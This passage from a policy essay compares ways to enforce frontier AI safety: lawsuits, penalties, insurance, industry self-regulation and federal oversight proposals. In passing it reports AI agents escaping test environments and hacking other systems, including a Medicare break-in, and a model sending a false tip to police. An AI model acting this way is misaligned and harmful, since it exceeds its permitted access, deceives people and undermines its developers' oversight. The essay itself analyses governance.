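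California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Its most important request is probably an order requiring OpenAI to use proper monitoring and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If OpenAI disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court, but a judge would first have to decide what counts as secure, without the NRC's engineers and detailed rules.

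California also has a lot to lose if the industry leaves. According to an August study cited in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a government that depends this much on two companies may hesitate to seek the most severe remedies.

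### Other suits and investigations

Days earlier, four advocacy groups had used the same law to ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Their examples include an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police. This supports OpenAI's point that other developers have similar problems, though it doesn't excuse OpenAI's conduct. Private plaintiffs must normally show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so these groups could lose before the court considers whether the models are safe.

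Other states are investigating. Several attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI about the attack on 4 August, and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, such as harm from dangerous medical advice.

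### Penalties compared with revenue

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing allow a comparison of these penalties with a developer's income. The company's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

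| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn it in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law, one violation | $2,500 | About 1 second |
| S.B. 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| EU, 3% of 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, 3% of revenue from January to September 2026 | $993 million | 5 days |

The EU bases a fine on the whole previous year, so one imposed in 2027 could be higher than the last figure.

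The total also depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two named defendants in California's suit, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If each of the 80 broke S.B. 53, the maximum would be $80 million. But in a case about misleading statements, a court may count the statements rather than the incidents. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted more than 240,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each, and the state won $302 million.

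Even the maximum European fine would cost a company much less than a halt in sales. If a regulator stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 30 days, the company would lose about $5.5 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer could treat a $1 million fine as a normal cost of launching early.

### Whether negligence law is enough

Some people argue that voluntary standards don't need special penalties because negligence law already gives them force. Under that law, anyone who carelessly injures another person may have to pay damages, and courts often judge carelessness by what others in the industry do. If most leading developers monitor their agents during tests, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

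Courts can also require more precautions than an industry usually takes. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. The court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI developer therefore can't be sure of escaping liability just because its competitors' frameworks are equally weak.

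A company's own promises may also expose it to liability. A person who takes on the job of protecting others and does it carelessly can be liable for "negligent undertaking", at least if the carelessness increased the danger or the victims relied on the protection. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes this claim, along with claims of negligence and defective design. If courts accept the negligent undertaking claim, a published promise to monitor a model could create a duty to do so properly.

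But this argument has serious limits, because negligence law compensates people who have suffered harm and so does little about near misses. It also often excludes purely financial losses. California's highest court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak could not claim for customers they lost when residents moved away. If a cyberattack stopped thousands of companies from trading, many of them might also be unable to claim for their losses.

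Victims also have to prove what caused their injury. After a biological attack, they would have to show that the attacker got important help from a particular model and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented it. The developer would blame the attacker, who chose to commit the crime.

Liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $200 billion caused an accident that did $2 trillion in damage, it could pay for only a tenth of the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same carelessness could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for some of the risk while it still had the money. Courts would need a rough estimate of that risk, which nobody can yet make with much confidence.

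Liability can still cost developers a lot when the law makes harm easy to prove. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had copied books from pirate libraries, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of S.B. 53. Copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work, so the authors didn't have to show how much they had lost on each book. The law sets no such minimum for victims of an unsafe AI test.

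### Compulsory insurance

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has provided a way to pay for nuclear accidents that cost more than any single company could pay. An American operator must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 94 reactors, the insurance and the shared payments provide over $15 billion. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove that the operator was negligent.

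In return, the law limits the industry's liability to roughly this amount, and Congress must decide what to do about any further damage. The cover was more than enough for Three Mile Island, where insurers paid about $71 million. It would fall far short after an accident like Fukushima, whose total cost the Japanese government estimated in 2016 at about $190 billion. Critics see the limit as a subsidy because the public bears the largest risks.

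Insurers also influence nuclear safety. Their engineers inspect plants and recommend improvements, and the operator's premium depends partly on the results. An operator needs insurance to keep its licence, so it can't easily ignore an insurer that threatens to withdraw. But insurance didn't prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and insurers have less reason to worry about damage above the limit of their coverage, because they wouldn't have to pay for it.

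AI developers have no such system. Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The company's insurance didn't fully cover the copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

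Many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. Both kinds of policy might exclude an agent that escapes from a test. Cyber insurance can pay for stolen data or lost business, but usually not for injuries, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. The specialists it cites think insurers may impose their own standards for AI before governments pass comprehensive rules.

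Insurers would need to measure the risk before they could set useful standards, and AI has little accident history. Nuclear insurers faced the same difficulty in 1957 but managed because the law capped their exposure and the government already licensed and inspected the plants.

Five frontier AI developers could match the $15 billion available for reactors if each promised about $3 billion to a shared pool. Anthropic could afford that, since it has $131 billion on hand according to thezvi's reading of its filing. Each member would lose money if its least careful competitor had an accident, so it would have good reason to want that competitor inspected.

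## When industries have regulated themselves

Companies that suffer from each other's accidents have sometimes written common safety rules and policed them without waiting for a government. American chemical makers did so after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and nuclear operators did so after the Three Mile Island accident. The chemical makers' association hardly punished anyone, so its programme is the better test of whether an industry can regulate itself without a government regulator's backing.

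### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether it worked.

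The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could in theory satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

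King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

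Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis, which depended on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study found no sign that the programme reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it slowed improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so an association that published only its members' figures could have claimed a great success.

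*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways such schemes fail. Bad performers join to look respectable, members sign up and then make little effort, and other companies enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the 2000 study was too weak to settle the question. The study's stricter analysis relied on the few plants whose status changed and on unreliable output data. A plant whose production fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Companies may also have joined because they found it unusually hard to cut pollution and wanted help.

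To correct for this, they looked for reasons for a company to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Dow Chemical might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, but that pressure wouldn't directly make it clean up a plant in Louisiana. The final version of the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. That would cancel out nearly four years of the average plant's progress.

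The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When the economists matched members' plants with similar ones elsewhere, the estimate was 0.66, less than a quarter as large. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

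A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, voluntary rules should work better at preventing the theft of a model, which seriously harms the developer, than at preventing a biological attack on people outside the company.

From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no clear effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The certifiers examined management systems rather than emissions, which may be why so little changed.

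The programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, but less once the industry had its self-regulatory body. This is worrying because companies that suffer less from a careless competitor's accidents have less reason to make that competitor improve.

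### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes how INPO worked at the time.

INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each plant every two years. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched the crew handle simulated emergencies. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 (which meant a shutdown).

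Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. Executives whose plants had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. About 40% of plants got a 1, and INPO recognized those plants at a dinner afterwards.

Operators of plants with top grades also paid less for coverage from an industry-owned insurer, which required each operator to stay in INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight. No operator had ever tried to leave INPO.

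INPO didn't have this authority from the start. According to a presentation published by CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it gained more power after a review by senior executives.

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including staff asleep on the job. They returned repeatedly and wrote letters, but the owner's response didn't satisfy them. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

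More than two years of peer pressure had failed to fix Peach Bottom before the NRC closed it, though admirers cite the plant as proof that peers can discipline each other. INPO also told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, so an operator that ignored its peers could expect a visit from a regulator with legal powers. King and Lenox call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they borrow from Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO.

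American reactors became safer. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the oil spill commission reported that radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. But the commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped". Over the same period the NRC tightened its own rules and placed resident inspectors at the plants, while operators gained experience and bought better equipment.

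Nobody can separate these causes by comparing members with non-members, because all the operators joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is typical of industries with few companies. The statistical evidence for the best-known success in self-regulation is therefore weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's disappointing results.

INPO also missed problems, including at Davis-Besse, which it was inspecting during the years when acid ate through the reactor's lid. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether a body can be impartial when the industry pays for it. James Ellis, INPO's former president, listed independence from its board, its members and the regulator among the reasons it worked. But the board consists mainly of industry chief executives and approves INPO's budget, which limits that independence.

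### Joint safety programmes in aviation

Airlines run several voluntary programmes with the FAA. In one, an airline collects recordings from routine flights, checks them for problems such as landing approaches flown too fast, and shares the results without names. In another, employees report their own mistakes to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA, which agrees on a remedy such as retraining.

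People who admit honest mistakes in this way normally avoid a penalty, as they do when they report to NASA. An AI agency could offer developers similar protection only if it had the power to penalize them.

Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. The team works out which kinds of accident kill the most people and which measures would prevent them, and its members then adopt those measures voluntarily. It aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and the FAA says the risk had fallen by 83% by 2008. Voluntary action didn't produce all of that improvement, because the FAA made some of the measures compulsory.

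Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power for lessons about AI. They say industry consortia played a key part in making both industries safer, and think such groups could do the same for frontier AI by using the companies' expertise and money. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they don't leave everything to the companies.

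*Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes an AI version of the aviation team that would include companies, regulators and academics. The closest thing so far is the information-sharing within the Frontier Model Forum, which, unlike the aviation team, has no regulator among its members. In an issue brief, the Forum warns against confusing this information-sharing with other channels that carry different obligations.

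### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Self-regulation seems to work best when an industry has few companies, an accident at one hurts them all, someone inspects them, and an outsider can punish those that don't cooperate.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | 130 to 160 members out of about 1,500 companies | 26 operators, all members | About a dozen developers with published frameworks |
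| Shared fate | The public blamed the whole industry | One accident could threaten every plant | Partial, since competitors may gain customers |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Every plant, every two years | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms the companies agreed to |
| Outside threat | Pollution laws, but no penalty for breaking the codes | The NRC could shut a plant | Fines in some states and European orders to withdraw a model, but no US licence to lose |

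Frontier AI has few enough companies for self-regulation, but they compete much harder than nuclear operators did. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in separate areas at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by helping each other. RAND examined security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and reported that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether AI companies' voluntary security commitments are enough. Some important developers, such as DeepSeek, are in China, where an American industry body would have little influence.

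Competition between AI companies would make INPO's inspection method harder to copy. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks reading its training records. Michael Bromwich, who was in charge of regulating American offshore drilling, raised the same problem when the oil spill commission considered a body like INPO for the oil industry. An AI body could use neutral inspectors instead, but companies would then miss some of what nuclear plants learn when their engineers inspect other plants. Antitrust law can also limit how far competitors punish each other.

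Companies have a reason to accept such intrusions when one company's failure can hurt the rest. The NRC attributes INPO's unusual authority partly to the industry's recognition that any one operator's actions affect all the others. An accident can even affect operators in other countries, as when Germany closed eight of its reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

AI developers are less affected by one another's accidents. California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although advocacy groups have also sued four other companies. If governments responded to one company's accident by halting all frontier training, other developers would have much more reason to care how that company runs its tests.

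Without inspection, a company can also choose flattering measures of its safety. In 2009 BP reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in ten years. It had concentrated on workers' injuries and paid too little attention to the danger of explosions, even after one at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 more in 2010. An AI developer could similarly report how rarely its chatbot gives harmful answers while neglecting what its agents do during internal tests.

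The threat from outside also has to last. Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government distrusted. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, the oil industry promised large sums for research on spill cleanup, but *Changing Business as Usual* records that companies soon forgot those commitments. In the United States, AI developers face lawsuits, state fines and the possibility of another sudden export ban, but none of these is as steady or predictable as the NRC's power over a reactor.

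### The case for voluntary frameworks

In February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford set out the arguments for company commitments in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He wrote that "getting good regulations is actually hard, especially when you have to anticipate the challenges". Companies can also change a voluntary rule much sooner than governments can change a bad law. Wildeford blames the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews of major federal projects, for delaying clean energy for years.

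INPO supports this argument, because the nuclear industry created it within months and started inspections while the NRC was still revising its own rules. Responsible Care is a counterexample. Its members took 16 years to require outside certification, although no law prevented them from doing it sooner. AI companies have revised their frameworks much faster, but some revisions weakened the frameworks.

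INPO and Responsible Care also began only after disasters. Three Mile Island was a relatively mild warning for the nuclear industry, since it caused no immediate deaths. Wildeford shares the SaferAI researchers' worry that an AI catastrophe could be irreversible, and he expected governments would soon need to go beyond voluntary commitments. The Hugging Face break-in could be a similar warning for the AI industry if companies and governments act on it.

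Another argument is that companies can try out rules before lawmakers adopt them. Wildeford writes that showing a practice works voluntarily is "crucial for its eventual codification into law". In the late 1990s, for example, American airlines began installing an improved system to warn pilots of nearby mountains, and the FAA made such systems compulsory in 2000. In AI, California required frameworks about two years after Anthropic published the first one.

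A voluntary rule can take the place of a law. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, wrote a safety management standard for offshore drilling in 1993. The government made it compulsory in October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Electricity companies that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

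A trial is also useful only if someone can measure the result. Researchers could test Responsible Care because a separate law made all large factories report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the program. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish far less comparable data, so lawmakers can see which practices companies have adopted but often can't tell whether those practices work.

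The most convincing argument for voluntary frameworks is that regulators know too little. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they promised to draw on their "technical and operational expertise", according to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*. The oil spill commission similarly thought government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the drilling industry's knowledge, partly because of pay. INPO solved that problem by paying industry salaries. It had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010.

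But expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess many of their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks knew their investments far better than the regulator, but Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. The commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008.

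The oil spill commission wanted an expert safety body for drilling that would supplement government inspectors and be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of lobbying against stricter rules. But in 2011 the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

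## Proposals for outside enforcement of AI safety

American plans for an AI safety enforcer range from a body that companies would largely run themselves to one that could refuse them permission to operate. As of early December 2026, all were voluntary, unfinished or waiting for a vote.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

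1. The company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The internal team would fill a common gap, since seven of the twelve published company frameworks scored zero on internal audit. But National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the results. The accord also doesn't specify what a board committee should do about a serious finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method, so six companies could commission very different audits and all claim to comply.

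The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's. A developer's duties grow with its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, according to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026):

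- **Every developer of such a model** must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- **A large developer**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, must also register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a framework, and hire an auditor each year to check that it did.
- **A very large developer**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

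A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. This would close the largest gap in S.B. 53, which lets a company comply by following a weak framework it wrote itself.

The bill sets no numerical limit on risk. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its models to cure cancer could use that test to justify almost any level of risk, so the test's strictness would depend largely on how sceptical the verifier was.

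The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to answer, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the answer was good enough. The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to answer. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, though later regulations might require companies to act on some of them.

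The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The procedure has three steps:

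1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The company can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

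The government could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days based on one finding. A court could intervene during the first 45 days only if the company raised a constitutional claim.

This is the closest any of these plans comes to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, an amount Anthropic earned about every 80 minutes in the third quarter. The threat of up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations would probably be a much stronger deterrent.

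The bill would also fix a weakness in California's reporting rules by requiring developers to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Medicare break-in to the US government within three days of discovering it. But the bill doesn't require developers to tell the victim, so Australia might still have waited to learn of it.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

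OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and had never before backed a federal audit requirement. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would widen incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

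### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

Other proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Congress first authorised such bodies in 1938. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must now belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. FINRA writes rules for its members, but the SEC must approve most of these rules before they take effect. FINRA's staff inspect firms and can fine them or ban individual brokers. Anyone FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

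FINRA has missed some serious frauds. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that FINRA had passed up several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's scheme, which cost investors about $7 billion.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an AI version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. It would cover models that scored highly enough on a regularly updated set of tests. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, the models would have to pass it before release in the United States.

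Test scores are a better trigger than computation in one way, because they would catch a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But the body would choose the tests, so companies with influence over it could help decide which of their competitors it covered.

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nobody appears to have set it up by early December.

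Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. AI companies and Wall Street firms would jointly set safety standards, and the watchdog would report to the SEC. The plan did not specify how the watchdog would be funded, what it would test or what the SEC would do. In a later account, the watchdog would report to a Treasury official instead, so the choice of supervisor may not be settled.

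An AI version of FINRA would need a law making membership compulsory, as FINRA has, or the least careful developers could stay out. The agency supervising it would need AI experts of its own. The SEC understands stockbroking well enough to reject a bad FINRA rule, but it has little experience of judging tests for biological weapons.

The government would probably need to make the final decision on whether to block a model. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use on its own.

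### Anthropic's draft bill

Lab leaders disagree about whether the government itself should make these decisions. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted "an FAA for AI" that could block a release immediately. The draft bill Anthropic later shared with Congress is more cautious.

Under a proposal described by Baker Botts, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but couldn't halt it alone. Every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model.

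The trigger is a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The draft is based on Anthropic's earlier framework, which applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge, since the government restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days in June without one. But judges rarely have technical staff, and an escaped model could do a lot of damage before a hearing.

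### Jayapal's charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would go much further. On 1 October she released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet turned into a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. All would have to renew their charters every 10 years.

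High-risk systems would have to be tested in isolated government facilities and then receive federal approval before release. Companies would have to build in an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger. Executives would certify each quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying.

This is the only one of these plans that would require full licences from the start, and it has serious practical problems. It doesn't define "AI company". It would have Congress approve each large AI company, which would give lobbyists a chance to influence every decision. National banks, the plan's model, get their charters from a specialist agency instead. The framework would also prevent a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have to break themselves up. That may be a good idea for other reasons, but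 it would make a safety law much harder to pass.

| Proposal | Covers | Who sets the limit | Who gives permission | Who checks | Who punishes or stops a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Each company | Nobody outside | An auditor the company chooses | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger ones | Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Nobody; large developers only register | Auditors and licensed verifiers the company hires | Commerce can suspend a model; federal and state attorneys general can seek fines |
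| Hassabis's body | Models above set test scores | The body | Nobody at first, the body later | The body | The body could keep a failing model off the US market once reviews are compulsory |
| Treasury plan | Undecided | Industry and Wall Street jointly | Undecided | The body | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Developers write safety plans; the law sets the trigger for a halt | Nobody | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
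| Jayapal's charters | All "AI companies" | Federal authorities | Congress or a new authority | Government testers and certified non-profits | Inspectors can order a shutdown |

Other members of Congress have proposed simpler measures. According to Crowell & Moring, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, and Ted Lieu would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

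### Staff, access and money

Whichever plan Congress chose, the enforcer would need people who can test frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that most of them now work for private companies. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the hiring to private verifiers, who can pay more than the government, but the Under Secretary would still need staff able to judge how good the verifiers are.

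The bill would give Commerce 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and companies another year after the first suitable verifier is licensed. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the largest developers might not need a verifier until early 2029. The shortage of specialists makes some delay unavoidable, but developers will probably have replaced their best models several times by then.

The FRONTIER Act is strongest on access. It would give verifiers a legal right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including those involved in a company's internal use of its models. This is far more than OpenAI has offered any of its four assessors. Under Hassabis's plan, access would at first depend on the developer's goodwill. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every company's models would become a prime target for spies.

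Funding is harder to get right. The same article compares company-funded evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose investments they rated. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier, as polluting factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the company and recommended a good enough fix. However, it could not be sued over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct. Assigning verifiers at random, or at least letting the government choose them, would be a simpler protection.

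FINRA's funding model wouldn't transfer easily to AI. More than 3,000 firms pay for FINRA, so no single broker can do much harm by threatening to withhold its fees. If five AI companies shared the cost of a watchdog equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests using only non-industry money for the work of defining what counts as safe, while companies pay for shared testing tools. Another solution is the NRC's arrangement, in which reactor operators pay compulsory fees but Congress decides how much the agency may spend.

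The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of this, in which large developers would pay fees only to cover the cost of registration. Congress would have to fund the rest of the Under Secretary's work each year, and could weaken the office by cutting its budget.

### Keeping politics out

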